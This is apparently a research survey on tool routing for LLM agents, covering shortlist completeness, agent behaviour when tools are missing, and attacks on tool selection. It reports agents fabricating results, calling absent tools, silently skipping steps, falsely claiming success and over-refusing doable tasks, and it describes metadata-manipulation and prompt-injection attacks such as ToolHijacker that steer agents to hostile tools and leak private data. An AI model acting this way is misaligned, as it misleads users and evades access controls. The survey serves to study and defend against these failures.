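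The method depends on a stable catalog and a model that the developer can retrain. Each new tool needs a code, and the model has to learn what that code means. For a fast-changing catalog like Arcade's, it is more practical to use a router that can read a new tool's definition as soon as it appears.

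## How often does a shortlist leave out a tool the task needs?

How often a shortlist leaves out a needed tool depends on the size of the catalog and on whether one counts tools or tasks. On a public benchmark with more than 44,000 tools, Arcade's router found every needed tool for fewer than half of the requests. In live sessions with a catalog of 100 tools, its first search found every needed tool 93% of the time.

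### Counting tools and counting tasks

Recall@k is the share of a task's needed tools that appear in the top *k*, averaged over tasks. Completeness@k is the share of tasks whose needed tools all appear in the top *k*. Partee and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find an issue and then edit it. If the shortlist has the edit tool but not the find tool, the agent can't get the issue's identifier, so the task fails. Recall@k for that task is still 50%, but Completeness@k is zero.

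Recall can therefore make a poor router look as good as a better one. Suppose 100 tasks need two tools each. Router A finds both tools for 60 tasks and neither for the other 40. Router B finds both for 20 tasks and only one for the other 80. Both have a recall of 60%, but A's completeness is 60% and B's is 20%.

Figures for single calls also flatter a router when tasks take several steps. Copilot's embedding-based selection had the right tool visible 94.5% of the time. If calls were independent, the chance that all five calls in a task would find their tool visible would be

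0.945⁵ ≈ 0.75.

With ten calls, the chance that all of them succeed would be 57%. With Copilot's default static list, which has 69.0% coverage, the chance would be only 16% even for five calls.

Real calls are not independent, because an agent may use one tool to read ten files, and whether the router finds that tool decides all ten calls. GitHub also expects agents to use similar tools together, and a router that finds one of them will often find the rest. Misses therefore tend to cluster in certain tasks. If 5.5% of calls lack their tool and every task has five calls, the share of tasks with no misses could be anywhere from 72.5% to 94.5%. The low end applies if each miss falls in a different task and the high end if the misses fill whole tasks, so the figure of 75% is close to the worst case.

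### What ToolRet measures

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ToolRet benchmark, which merges 34 datasets into 7,615 requests and a single catalog of 43,215 tools. About 86% of the tools are web services, and the rest are code functions and custom applications. A router ranks the catalog for each request, and the benchmark compares its top ten with the tools that the original dataset marked as correct, without having an agent attempt the task.

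No router reached a Completeness@10 of 35% when given only the request. BM25 averaged 22.2% across the three kinds of tools, and the best combination, a large embedding model followed by a cross-encoder, averaged 34.1%. One difficulty is that requests and tool definitions share few words. Their overlap was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 in MTEB, a standard collection of search tests. Most of the models had also been trained on document search and not on finding tools.

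Scores rose as high as 48.9% when each request came with an instruction describing what kind of tool to look for. But GPT-4o wrote those instructions to fit the correct tools, so they partly reveal which tools are correct.

In October 2026, Partee and colleagues, who all work for Arcade, published results for Arcade's router on the released version of ToolRet, which has 7,961 requests and 44,453 tools. The router's top ten results included every needed tool for 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25. Its recall@10, the average share of needed tools found in the top ten, was 55.2%. The top ten included every needed tool most often for code functions (54.3% of requests) and least often for custom applications (27.2%).

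The lead over BM25 is more informative than the 45.2%, because scores depend on the test software. BM25 averaged 25.4% across the three kinds of tools in Arcade's version of the test and 22.2% in the original.

An overall score also mixes easy requests with hard ones. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) found that 55% of ToolRet's requests need only one tool, and compared several routers on requests that need different numbers of tools. This version of the test was easier because each router searched only the tools from the request's own dataset. The table gives Completeness@10 for a general embedding model, an embedding model trained on tool data (the first stage of a router called COLT), and a method in which a language model splits the request before the search.

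| Tools needed | Requests | General model | Trained on tool data | Splitting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,402 | 67.2% | 64.2% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 1,937 | 42.6% | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 1,089 | 16.9% | 23.4% | 23.3% |
| 4 or more | 533 | 12.9% | 12.9% | 16.9% |
| All | 7,961 | 50.7% | 52.3% | 52.0% |

The overall scores are nearly equal, but the general model does worse on requests that need two or three tools. A developer whose agents mostly do multi-step work could easily choose the wrong router by relying on the bottom row.

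### When one tool depends on another

Zhang also tested routers on two sets of multi-step tasks. AppWorld has 456 functions from simulated everyday apps, and each of its 345 test requests needs 2 to 12 of them, with a median of six. Many of the needed functions are prerequisites that the user never mentions, such as logging in. MCP-Bench has 103 tasks and 257 tools from real MCP servers. This time the shortlist had room for 16 tools.

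BM25 never found every needed tool for an AppWorld request, and did so for 12.6% of the MCP-Bench tasks. Only two of the methods found every needed tool for more than 10% of AppWorld requests. The full version of COLT, trained on 75 to 90 labeled requests from each test, did so for 32.8% of AppWorld requests and 58.3% of MCP-Bench tasks. AnyTool, in which a language model browses the catalog by category, reached 30.1% and 39.8% without training, but it typically needed more than 30 model calls and about five minutes per request.

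These results also show that misses cluster in certain requests. COLT found 70.2% of the needed tools on AppWorld. If every request needed six tools and COLT found each one independently, it would find all six only 12% of the time, but its actual completeness was 32.8%. Some of that difference is because many requests need fewer than six tools.

Zhang then gave COLT's shortlists to AppWorld's standard agent for 60 tasks. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks with a complete shortlist and on 2 of the 39 with an incomplete one. When Zhang supplied the correct tools for those 39, it succeeded on 26. Missing tools therefore explain most of the failures, but some tasks were also too hard for the agent.

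Neither catalog really needed a router. At about 60,000 to 65,000 tokens, each fits in the input of the model Zhang used. Showing the model every tool would have used more tokens on every call, but it wouldn't have left out any tool the task needed.

### Misses in live sessions

In Arcade's sessions with Codex and gpt-5.6-luna, the agent's first search returned every tool the workflow required in 304 of 327 sessions. In the other 23, the first search missed the tools for 24 required calls. For 13 of these calls, no search returned the tool. For 10, a later search returned it when the agent asked about a part of the task it had initially left out. Partee and colleagues classify only the remaining one as a ranking error, and conclude that most misses came from how the agent divided the task.

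Missing tools were also not the main reason sessions failed. Fifty-one of the 327 sessions failed, so at least 28 failed even though the first search had returned every tool the task needed. About as many sessions failed with the static list, which left no tools out.

There are several reasons why the router did so much better here than on ToolRet:

- With five results per description, three descriptions could bring back up to 15% of the 100 live tools. On ToolRet, ten results are about 0.02% of the catalog.
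- The agent could search for each part of the task separately instead of passing on the user's whole request.
- ToolRet merges many datasets, so its catalog contains tools with overlapping functions, but only the ones named in the original dataset count as correct.
- The live tools came from well-known applications such as Gmail and Slack, and Arcade had trained its ranking models on examples of tasks and suitable tools.

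Partee and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately, and they didn't run the workflows against Arcade's full catalog. The 327 sessions were repeated runs of only 30 workflows. The 93% is good evidence about searching 100 familiar tools, but it could be much too high for a company that gives its agents access to a whole catalog.

### A larger live catalog

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 95 everyday tasks with 527 working tools from 70 MCP servers. The agents could search for tools, with five results per search, and run the ones they found. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4 completed 71%, while most of the other ten models completed between 30% and 50%. A language model judged success and agreed with human judges about four times in five.

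Human annotators then sorted the failures of the two Claude models by cause. In 50% of them, the agent wrote a reasonable query but the search didn't return a suitable tool. Another 13% involved a bad query, and 18% an incorrect call to the right tool. The last 18% had other causes, such as network timeouts. The two models failed about a quarter of their tasks, so faulty retrieval made them fail roughly one task in eight. Stronger models have since replaced both, but they still can't call a tool that their searches never return.

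Returning five tools per search instead of one raised the share of tasks Sonnet 4 completed from 64% to 79%, but returning ten raised it no further. On AppWorld, however, a longer shortlist would have caught many of the tools that COLT missed, because 58% of them ranked between 17th and 50th. Developers should check where the missing tools rank before lengthening a shortlist.

### Two tests of Anthropic's search

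Two companies tested Anthropic's tool search soon after its release in November 2025. Both sell competing products.

*We Threw 4,000 Tools at Anthropic's New Tool Search* (Gustin, 2025) reports Arcade's test of 25 tasks with 4,027 tools. The right tool appeared in the search results for 14 tasks (56%) with pattern search and 16 (64%) with BM25. With so few tasks, the true rate for BM25 could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%, and the difference between the two methods is too small to show which is better. The failures are still striking because the requests were so ordinary. For example, the search didn't return `Gmail_SendEmail` for a request to email a colleague.

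Stacklok, which makes software for running MCP servers, ran a much larger test in December 2025. A language model wrote one request for each of 2,792 tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for the tool each request needed. Anthropic's search returned the right tool for 48% of requests, compared with 98% for Stacklok's own search, which combines BM25 with embeddings. Claude selected the right tool for 34% of requests with Anthropic's search and 94% with Stacklok's.

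Retrieval can't fully explain the difference in selection, though Stacklok attributes the difference mainly to it. The model chose correctly in about 96% of the cases where Stacklok's search had returned the right tool, but in only about 71% of the cases where Anthropic's had.

Stacklok's requests were probably easier to match than real ones, because a model wrote each to fit a particular tool. One example asks for "a pull request" on GitHub, and the tool's name is `create_pull_request`. Neither company tested tasks that need several tools, so neither result shows how often a shortlist includes all the tools such a task needs.

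Anthropic still lists the same two versions of the search for Claude Fable 5.2, but the old percentages may not apply. The model writes the search queries, and a newer model may write better ones or try again after a poor result.

### Wording that doesn't match

A search can miss a tool when the user and the developer describe the same operation differently. In one LiveMCPBench task, the agent needed to convert a YouTube video to MP3. The search did not return a suitable tool whose description used the phrase "extracting audio tracks" instead.

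One remedy is to add the user's likely words to the search index. *Tool search* (2026) describes an optional field in Microsoft's Foundry platform for text that the search can read but the model never sees. For a tool called `execute_query`, the field could contain "analytics", "dashboard" and "SQL report". With such text added, the search's hit rate rose by about 56% and the whole system's accuracy rose by about 55%, to within about 4% of its accuracy when shown the full catalog. Microsoft doesn't give the starting rates or the number of requests, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

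Training the router also helps. Shi, Wang and colleagues trained several search models on more than 200,000 examples of requests paired with matching tools. The better shortlists raised the task success of GPT-3.5 and ToolLlama, two models of that period, by 10% to 20%.

It is safer not to rely on search for tools that an agent must never miss. Microsoft's platform automatically keeps frequently used tools visible to the model, but a developer has to manually pin a rarely used tool that matters in an emergency, such as one that replaces a stolen password.

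### Near-duplicate tools

A search misses more of the needed tools when the others in the pool are similar to them than when they are unrelated. *Too Many Tools, Too Much Confusion* (2026) took 100 requests that each needed at least four tools and added distractors to the pool. A search that returned ten tools found 89.0% of the needed ones when the pool had 50 random distractors, but only 59.7% when the distractors closely resembled the needed tools. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of similarity, because the researchers describe adding the closest distractors for each needed tool, which would make the pool with similar distractors larger.

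They then had a language model rewrite the tool descriptions, adding details and sample questions that each tool could answer. In a catalog of 2,032 tools, the number of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.90 fell from 117 to 68. Across 1,000 requests, Recall@10 rose from 28.8% to 40.3%. But the longer descriptions didn't help gpt-4o-mini when it chose directly from a pool with 50 close distractors. It found 43.2% of the needed tools with the new descriptions and 44.8% with the old ones.

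Some apparent misses are only disagreements about labels. In Arcade's test, the search failed a case because it returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos` instead of the expected `Youtube_SearchVideos`. *Toollery* (2026) reports similar cases among its own errors. For a request about `list_files`, its router returned that tool and some general help tools, but the benchmark's expected answer was `dartfx_help`.

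Shi, Wang and colleagues defend strict labels by arguing that tools with the same general purpose often differ in important details. For example, only one of two news search tools might support filtering by language. This justifies distinguishing some tools, but not penalizing a router for returning a true equivalent. LiveMCPBench avoids the problem by judging whether the agent completed the task, whichever tools it used.

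### Needs that appear midway

A request may not mention everything the agent will need. *SING* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the distance between two national parks. The request matches map and search tools, but the agent may also have to look up each park's coordinates and then calculate the distance.

AnyTool returned 241 incomplete results on AppWorld. In 162 of them, the main problem was that it found the function the user asked for but stopped before collecting the ones that supply that function's inputs. COLT was better at finding functions that are needed together because its training examples showed which ones belong together.

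Another remedy is to let the agent search again. In Arcade's sessions, later searches found the tools for 10 of the 24 missed calls. *SING* combines repeated searching with a graph that links each tool to the purposes it serves and to the tools that often follow it. With 7,471 tools to search, agents using it completed 45.1% of tasks on the MCP-Universe benchmark, compared with 35.0% for MCP-Zero, an earlier method that also lets an agent ask for tools partway through a task. Because both methods allow repeated searching, the improvement is evidence for the graph instead.

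Even with both, many needs went unmet. On another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, agents passed 65.2% of tasks when they started with the right servers and 40.2% when they had to find tools with *SING*.

### Tasks the agent splits badly

The agent may also search for the wrong thing. In LiveMCPBench, an agent that had to summarize the news and save it as a PDF might search for one tool that did both, although the catalog had a separate tool for each step. An agent may also leave a step out of its search, which was the main cause of misses in Arcade's sessions.

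*Too Many Tools, Too Much Confusion* tested showing the model the 15 tools that best match a request before it splits the request into steps, as a rough guide to what each step can be. With 50 close distractors, searching with the undivided request found 59.7% of the needed tools. Splitting without seeing any tools raised this to 69.9%, and splitting with the 15 tools in view raised it to 74.3%. Part of the gain over the undivided search comes from longer lists, since the split searches returned five tools per step and the undivided search returned ten in all.

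The method also helped when gpt-4o-mini made the final choice. The share of needed tools that the model selected rose from 34.0% to 49.4% on one benchmark, from 20.8% to 32.3% on another, and from 30.0% to 34.7% on ToolRet.

Splitting a request works only for steps that can be inferred from it. On AppWorld, Zhang's simpler version, which split requests without seeing the catalog, produced a complete shortlist 3.5% of the time. On ToolRet, it split 76% of the requests that needed only one tool, but still found the right tool about as often as a search with the original request.

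### Tools that match but don't work

A shortlist can leave the agent without a usable tool even when the tools' descriptions match the request. In *GRETEL*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) had an agent try the five tools whose descriptions best matched each request from ToolBench. Of these tools, 15% worked. For 42%, the agent couldn't construct a valid call, often because the request lacked a required detail. Another 25% ran but returned nothing useful, and 18% failed because of server errors or missing authorization.

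The 85% failure rate may not apply to a well-maintained catalog. Mo and colleagues cite a finding that 55.6% of ToolBench's web services no longer exist. Agent errors may also have caused some of the invalid calls, which a more capable model might have avoided.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to try each candidate before the real task begins and move the ones that work up the list. They report that this raised Pass Rate@10, their measure of whether the shortlist works in practice, from 69.0% to 82.6%. But the evidence is weak. When a real call fails, their system can have a language model invent a plausible successful response, and the ranking counts this in the tool's favor. Without the invented responses, Pass Rate@5 was 58.5% on a smaller set of requests, barely above the 58.1% for a language model that reordered the tools without trying any. They also report a Recall@5 of 88.3% and a Recall@10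 of 86.7%, which is impossible for a single ranking because the top ten includes the top five.

Trial runs are also unsuitable for many tools because the trial itself can have side effects. Testing a flight search is harmless, but a successful test of `send_email` sends a real email.

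## What do agents do when a needed tool is missing?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best models usually told the user when a needed tool was missing. Others called the missing tool anyway, used something else in its place, skipped the step, or reported work they hadn't done. Most of these tests reward an agent for stopping, but an agent with a router should often search again first.

### Six possible responses

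Suppose the router in the running example leaves out `send_email`. The agent can find the issue and raise its priority, but it has no obvious way to contact the person who reported it.

| Response | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Say so | The agent tells the user that it can't send email |
| Search again | The agent asks the router for a tool that sends email |
| Substitute another tool | The agent posts a comment on the issue, or sends the message through `shell` |
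| Call the absent tool | The agent guesses the name `send_email` and writes a call to it |
| Skip the step | The agent raises the priority and doesn't mention the email |
| Claim success | The agent tells the user that it has emailed the reporter |

If an agent has no email tool and posts a comment instead, that may be fine as long as it tells the user, who can then decide whether the comment is good enough. The shell is a riskier substitute because it can do far more than send a message. If the agent skips the email, a careful user may notice that its summary doesn't mention one. If the agent falsely reports that it sent the email, the user has no reason to check.

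### AgentAbstain

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether agents stop when they should. It ran 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated work environments. Each pair has a task the agent should carry out and a version it should decline or ask about, which differs by one change to the instructions, the data or the tools. In 34 pairs, the change removes a tool the task requires, and none of the remaining tools can replace it.

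If the task requires changing something, such as sending a message or deleting a file, a program checks the log for the calls that make the change. A language model (GPT-5.4) separately judges whether the agent's final reply declines the task or asks for clarification. To pass the altered version, the agent must make none of those calls, and its reply must decline or ask for clarification. If the task only asks for information, the grade depends on the reply alone. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it passes both versions, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

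The models averaged about 67% on the 34 pairs with a missing tool, ranging from 38.0% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This was the easiest of the benchmark's eight categories. They averaged 28% on the hardest, in which the agent finds conflicting evidence.

Models lost some points for reasons unrelated to missing tools. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.0%, but whenever it passed the normal version of a task, it also abstained when the tool was missing, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On tasks whose normal version they passed, GPT-5.5 abstained 77.8% of the time and the older GPT-5.4 abstained 87.5% of the time. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences mean little, and the companies have since released newer models.

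The scoring fails agents that make only some of the requested changes. In the running example, an agent that raised the issue's priority and then reported that it couldn't send the email would fail, because the log would contain one of the requested changes. Many users would be happy with that partial result. The rule makes more sense when one step is harmful without the next, as when an agent cancels a flight and then discovers that it can't book another.

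In individual runs, models responded differently to missing tools. In one task, the agent had to verify that disaster-relief supplies were available before requesting them, but the verification tool was missing. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools, invented quantities of water and medical kits, and reported a submission number that didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and offered the user three ways to proceed. In another task, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash had no tool for reading a financial-aid application, so they used other tools and reported their conclusions as if they had read it. In a third, the agent told the user that its word-counting tool was missing but still went ahead with the later steps.

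Across all eight categories, agents abstained properly in 59.9% of the altered tasks. They went ahead without warning in 19.7%, held back without saying so in 17.8%, and acted but claimed to have held back in the remaining 2.6%. Liu and colleagues count holding back silently as a failure because the user learns nothing from it.

### Calling a tool that isn't there

*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) examines what models do when a tool disappears partway through a conversation. The study uses the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. In 200 of the benchmark's conversations, a function needed for the user's request is missing for one turn and returns on the next. The model should say that it can't do what the user asked, then do it once the function is back.

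The benchmark's own score mostly doesn't measure this, because it compares the state of the simulated system with the correct state and skips turns on which the model should have done nothing.

| Model | Refused at some point | Passed the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| gpt-5.4 | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| gpt-5 | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| xLAM-2-8b | 10.0% | 73.5% |

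xLAM-2-8b, a small model trained specifically to call tools, had the highest benchmark score of these five and the lowest refusal rate. A developer who chose a model by its benchmark score would therefore pick the one least likely to report a missing tool.

Zhao and colleagues audited 78 of the conversations in which xLAM-2-8b never refused. In 92.3% of them, the model had called the missing function. The two raters were language models, but a call to a named function is easy to recognize.

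In one conversation, the user asked to buy Tesla stock while `place_order` was missing. The model checked the account and the share price, then called `place_order` anyway with the correct arguments. When the function became available on the next turn, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. The first order must therefore have gone through, which means the simulator ran a function that it had removed from the model's list. The cluster-management server described earlier had the same flaw. The model was wrong to call the missing function, but a harness that refused unlisted calls would have prevented the duplicate order.

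Other models skip the step that needs the missing tool. When `fillFuelTank` was missing and the user wanted the car refueled and started, Qwen3-8B started the engine and didn't mention fuel. When the function was available but the user forgot to say how much fuel to add, the model asked. It asked for missing details in 84.0% of the conversations where it needed to, but refused in only 40.0% of those with a missing function. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking a question resembles ordinary conversation, whereas refusing conflicts with training that rewards models for making calls.

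A router that chooses the tools can also omit one the agent needs. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) examines tasks that went worse when a method called ToolNet supplied the candidate tools. It reports five cases in which ToolNet's list lacked the required tool, and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B replied or gave up without calling it.

### The effect of reasoning training

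Training a model to reason can make it more likely to invent tools. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that could each be answered only with a particular one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. They tested models with no tools and with a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model used the irrelevant tool or made one up.

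They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools through reinforcement learning, once with a written reasoning step before each call and once without.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% |

The training data, rewards and settings were otherwise the same, so most of the increase came from the reasoning step. The trained model's scores on two tests of instruction following fell by less than three points, and its score on a test of tool calling rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so worse instruction following alone doesn't explain the increase. Reinforcement learning on math problems, with no tools involved, also increased hallucination.

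This doesn't show that reasoning models in general invent tools. The main results come from small open models released in 2025 or earlier. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised the rate of invented tools only from 5.1% to 8.8% when no tools were available, and several reasoning models in AgentAbstain did very well when a tool was missing.

The harder case, where the agent has an irrelevant tool, matters more for routers because a router that misses usually leaves the agent with a list of tools that don't fit and nothing to indicate that they don't. Qwen3-32B hallucinated in about half of the cases where it had an irrelevant tool, with reasoning on or off. The two versions of the test aren't exactly comparable, since users named the missing tool in one and only described the task in the other.

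### Missing or only hidden?

When an agent's shortlist has no tool for sending email, the agent can't tell whether the company lacks one or the router ranked `send_email` too low, because it can't see the full catalog. In the first case, the agent should say that there is no such tool. In the second, it should search for `send_email`.

Tests usually include only one of these situations. In AgentAbstain, the set of tools stays fixed throughout a task, so searching can't help. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) instructs agents to answer "STOP" when a required tool is missing, and forbids workarounds. If a router chose the agent's tools, the same instruction would make the task fail whenever the router left out a required tool. By contrast, *PlanBench-XL* (2026) blocks some of the tools that an agent's searches would return from a library of 1,665, but always leaves at least one way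 to finish the task, so giving up is always a mistake.

An agent could do well on one kind of test by always stopping and on the other by always searching. To rule out these habits, an experiment would need to give the same agent the same incomplete shortlist twice, once with the missing tool still in the catalog and once without it. The agent should search both times but abstain only when the tool doesn't exist. None of these tests does this, so a high score on AgentAbstain is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when a router shortlists its tools.

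Searching again sometimes works, as it did for some of the missed calls in Arcade's live sessions. It helps if the second search can return something new. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), the agent describes the capability it lacks, and if it repeats a query, the system leaves out the tools the agent already has and returns the next-best ones. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) includes an interface that also lets the agent list the tools it has tried and why they failed. A second model then searches the whole catalog and identifies which tools the agent should receive.

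The agent also has to know when to stop searching. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) finds that agents rarely stop using a source even after judging it useless. A harness can limit the number of searches, but a low limit will end some searches that would have succeeded.

A tool may also seem missing because access rules bar the agent from using it. If the gateway filters the catalog before the agent searches it, the search won't return the tool, and an agent that uses the shell instead may be bypassing a deliberate restriction. To avoid this, the agent would need to know that a rule is why it can't find the tool.

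### Telling the agent that tools are hidden

One remedy is to show the model the names of the hidden tools. OpenAI's tool search does this for individual functions, but Anthropic's doesn't. Neither company has published a comparison of how often models search again with and without the names.

The number of tokens needed to list the tool names depends on the size of the catalog. If a name takes ten tokens, 500 names take 5,000, which many developers could accept. Arcade's 8,200 names would take 82,000, far less than the full definitions but still a lot to send with every request. A long list of plausible names might also distract the model, though the earlier experiment with irrelevant skills suggests that bare names do less harm than descriptions.

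### Returning "no match"

A router that always returns its top five tools gives the agent no sign that none of them fits. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested an explicit signal in a related setting, where agents searched Wikipedia to answer questions. The researchers removed every passage containing the answer. The search tool then returned either irrelevant passages, as it normally would, or a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

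With the message, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 said they didn't know in 83.7% of cases on average, compared with 24.4% without it. Their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The message had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which said they didn't know in 3.2% of cases with it and 1.4% without it. They answered from memory instead, and were right about 39% of the time. An instruction in the system message worked better for these two, raising the share of cases where they said they didn't know to 17.3%.

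The wording made a large difference to Claude Haiku 4.5:

| What the search tool returned | Haiku 4.5 said it didn't know |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 28% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 29% |
| A message that it found nothing reliable | 57% |
| The message plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 81% |

These results may not carry over to tool search. An agent that can answer a question from memory still needs a tool to send an email, so Opus 5.5 might be more likely to heed the message in that case. The experiment still suggests that a router should not return poor matches with a warning attached, because the warning had almost no effect.

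It is also hard for a router to know when to signal that a tool is missing. Chandradevan and colleagues tested a detector based on BM25 scores, calibrated to interrupt at most 5% of answerable questions. It caught only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model that checked the passages caught 61% and 71%, but it also refused 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. A router that made wrongful refusals at that rate would often tell an agent that a tool doesn't exist when it does.

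### Instructions to hold back

Developers can also tell the model what to do when a tool is missing. Liu and colleagues added a paragraph to AgentAbstain's instructions telling agents to check that the available tools could do the job, never to substitute one tool for another, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. Across all eight categories, the share of pairs that Gemini 3 Flash got right rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it began refusing tasks it could have done.

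Yin and colleagues instructed the Qwen model trained to reason not to use tools it didn't have. This lowered its hallucination rate when no tools were available only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest refusals lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Rejecting unknown calls

A harness can refuse any call to a tool that isn't on the agent's current list. Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of handling such calls and calls with invented arguments. One replaced the call with a fixed refusal on the turn when the function was missing. In the missing-function conversations, none of the six models tested did worse with this method, and it raised xLAM-2-8b's pass rate from 73.5% to 82.0% and gpt-5.4's from 52.0% to 56.5%.

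The other method withdrew the call and told the model to try again without using a tool. The models refused more often, but their pass rates fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. For the five open models, at least half of these interventions came on the wrong turn, when the model should have been calling a tool. The detector compared calls with the list of functions at the start of the conversation, so it could flag a function that had since returned. A harness should therefore check against the current list. It also has an advantage over the model, because it can look up the name in the catalog and explain why the call failed:

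| Status of `send_email` | A useful reply from the harness |
|---|---|
| Not in the catalog | No such tool exists |
| In the catalog but not loaded | Here is the definition; try the call again |
| Excluded by an access rule | You may not use this tool; tell the user |

An organization that wants to keep its restricted tools secret would have to give the same reply in the first and last cases.

Rejecting calls doesn't help when an agent skips the email or falsely claims to have sent it, because there is no call to reject. For false claims, evidence from tools that fail suggests that a clear signal and instructions can help. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that the largest influence on whether an agent makes up a result is whether it receives a sign of the failure. A set of instructions cut dishonest replies by an order of magnitude, yet none of the nine agent frameworks in the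 study includes instructions for what to do when a tool fails. The harness can also check claimed actions against its own log. If the agent says it sent an email but the log shows no successful call that could have sent it, the harness can flag the reply before the user relies on it.

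## Can outsiders change which tools reach the shortlist?

A router ranks tools by their names and descriptions, and each tool's publisher writes both. Outsiders can therefore influence the ranking in a catalog where anyone can publish. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) lists the official MCP Registry, Smithery, Glama, mcp.so and OpenAI's GPT Store as catalogs of this kind. A publisher there needs little more than a free account or a cheap domain name. By default, these catalogs don't check publishers' identities, limit how many tools a publisher can add or review the text before it is published.

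Routers leave out needed tools by accident, and a hostile publisher can cause this deliberately. In the running example, the publisher might release a tool described as sending email that also copies each message elsewhere. The publisher could try to make the model choose this tool over the real `send_email` when both are on the shortlist, or could add enough tools to push `send_email` off the shortlist.

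### Winning the model's choice

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial version of the problem, in which a publisher wants its tool to get more business than its rivals. The researchers gave agents ten kinds of task, such as weather forecasts and email validation, with five suitable tools for each. With the original descriptions, the average tool received about 20% of the calls. The researchers then had a language model revise one tool's name and description over several rounds, using data on how often the agent chose it. They also tried adding a fixed claim that the tool was the best available and had many users.

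| Model | Original text | Revised text | Fixed praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The fixed praise worked better than the revisions for five of the six models, so unsupported claims were often enough to get a tool chosen. Since all five tools could do the job, a user might never notice the difference. Rival publishers would lose business, but the user would suffer only if the chosen tool did something harmful.

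In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a harmful tool. Their agents worked through ten simulated scenarios, such as managing investments, and had a made-up personal profile that they were told not to disclose. The harmful tool, added to the agents' other tools, asked for details from this profile. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools, the agent called the harmful tool in 81% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, the lowest rate, and in just over 95% with Gemma 3 27B, the highest. Almost all of these calls included the private details. The three open-weight models still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so their users would have seen little sign of trouble.

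Without that knowledge, the attack succeeded in 83% of cases with Gemma 3 27B and 77% with Llama 3.3 70B, but only 39% with Qwen2.5 32B and 23% with GPT-4o-mini. An attacker who needs a single tool to work on every kind of agent is therefore much less certain to succeed.

In both of these experiments, the agent already had the attacker's tool in its input. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack, ToolHijacker, in which the tool must first get past a router. The attacker adds a single tool to a catalog, aimed at one kind of task. They can't see the catalog, the router or the model, so they develop the attack on substitutes. In a catalog of 9,650 tools, the added tool reached the top five for 95% or 97% of requests, depending on how the researchers generated its description. The full attack's success rate ranged from 70% with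 Claude 3 Haiku to 96% with Llama 3.3 70B, and was about 85% with GPT-4o.

A further test on a catalog of 199 tools shows that getting a tool onto the shortlist and getting the model to choose it are separate problems. When the description was written only to match the likely requests, the tool reached every shortlist, but GPT-4o chose it 5% of the time. When the description was written only to influence the model, the tool reached 65% of shortlists and GPT-4o chose it for 63% of requests. With both kinds of text, the figures were 100% and 99%. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions mostly failed, because a description that doesn't match the request rarely gets past the router.

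Developers have since replaced most of the models in these three studies. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, tested newer ones in November 2026. Each agent connected to one legitimate MCP server and one that an outsider controlled. The outsider's tool copied different combinations of the legitimate tool's name, description and argument schema. Results were worst when all three matched. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often chose the outsider's tool, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked the user for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro did some of each.

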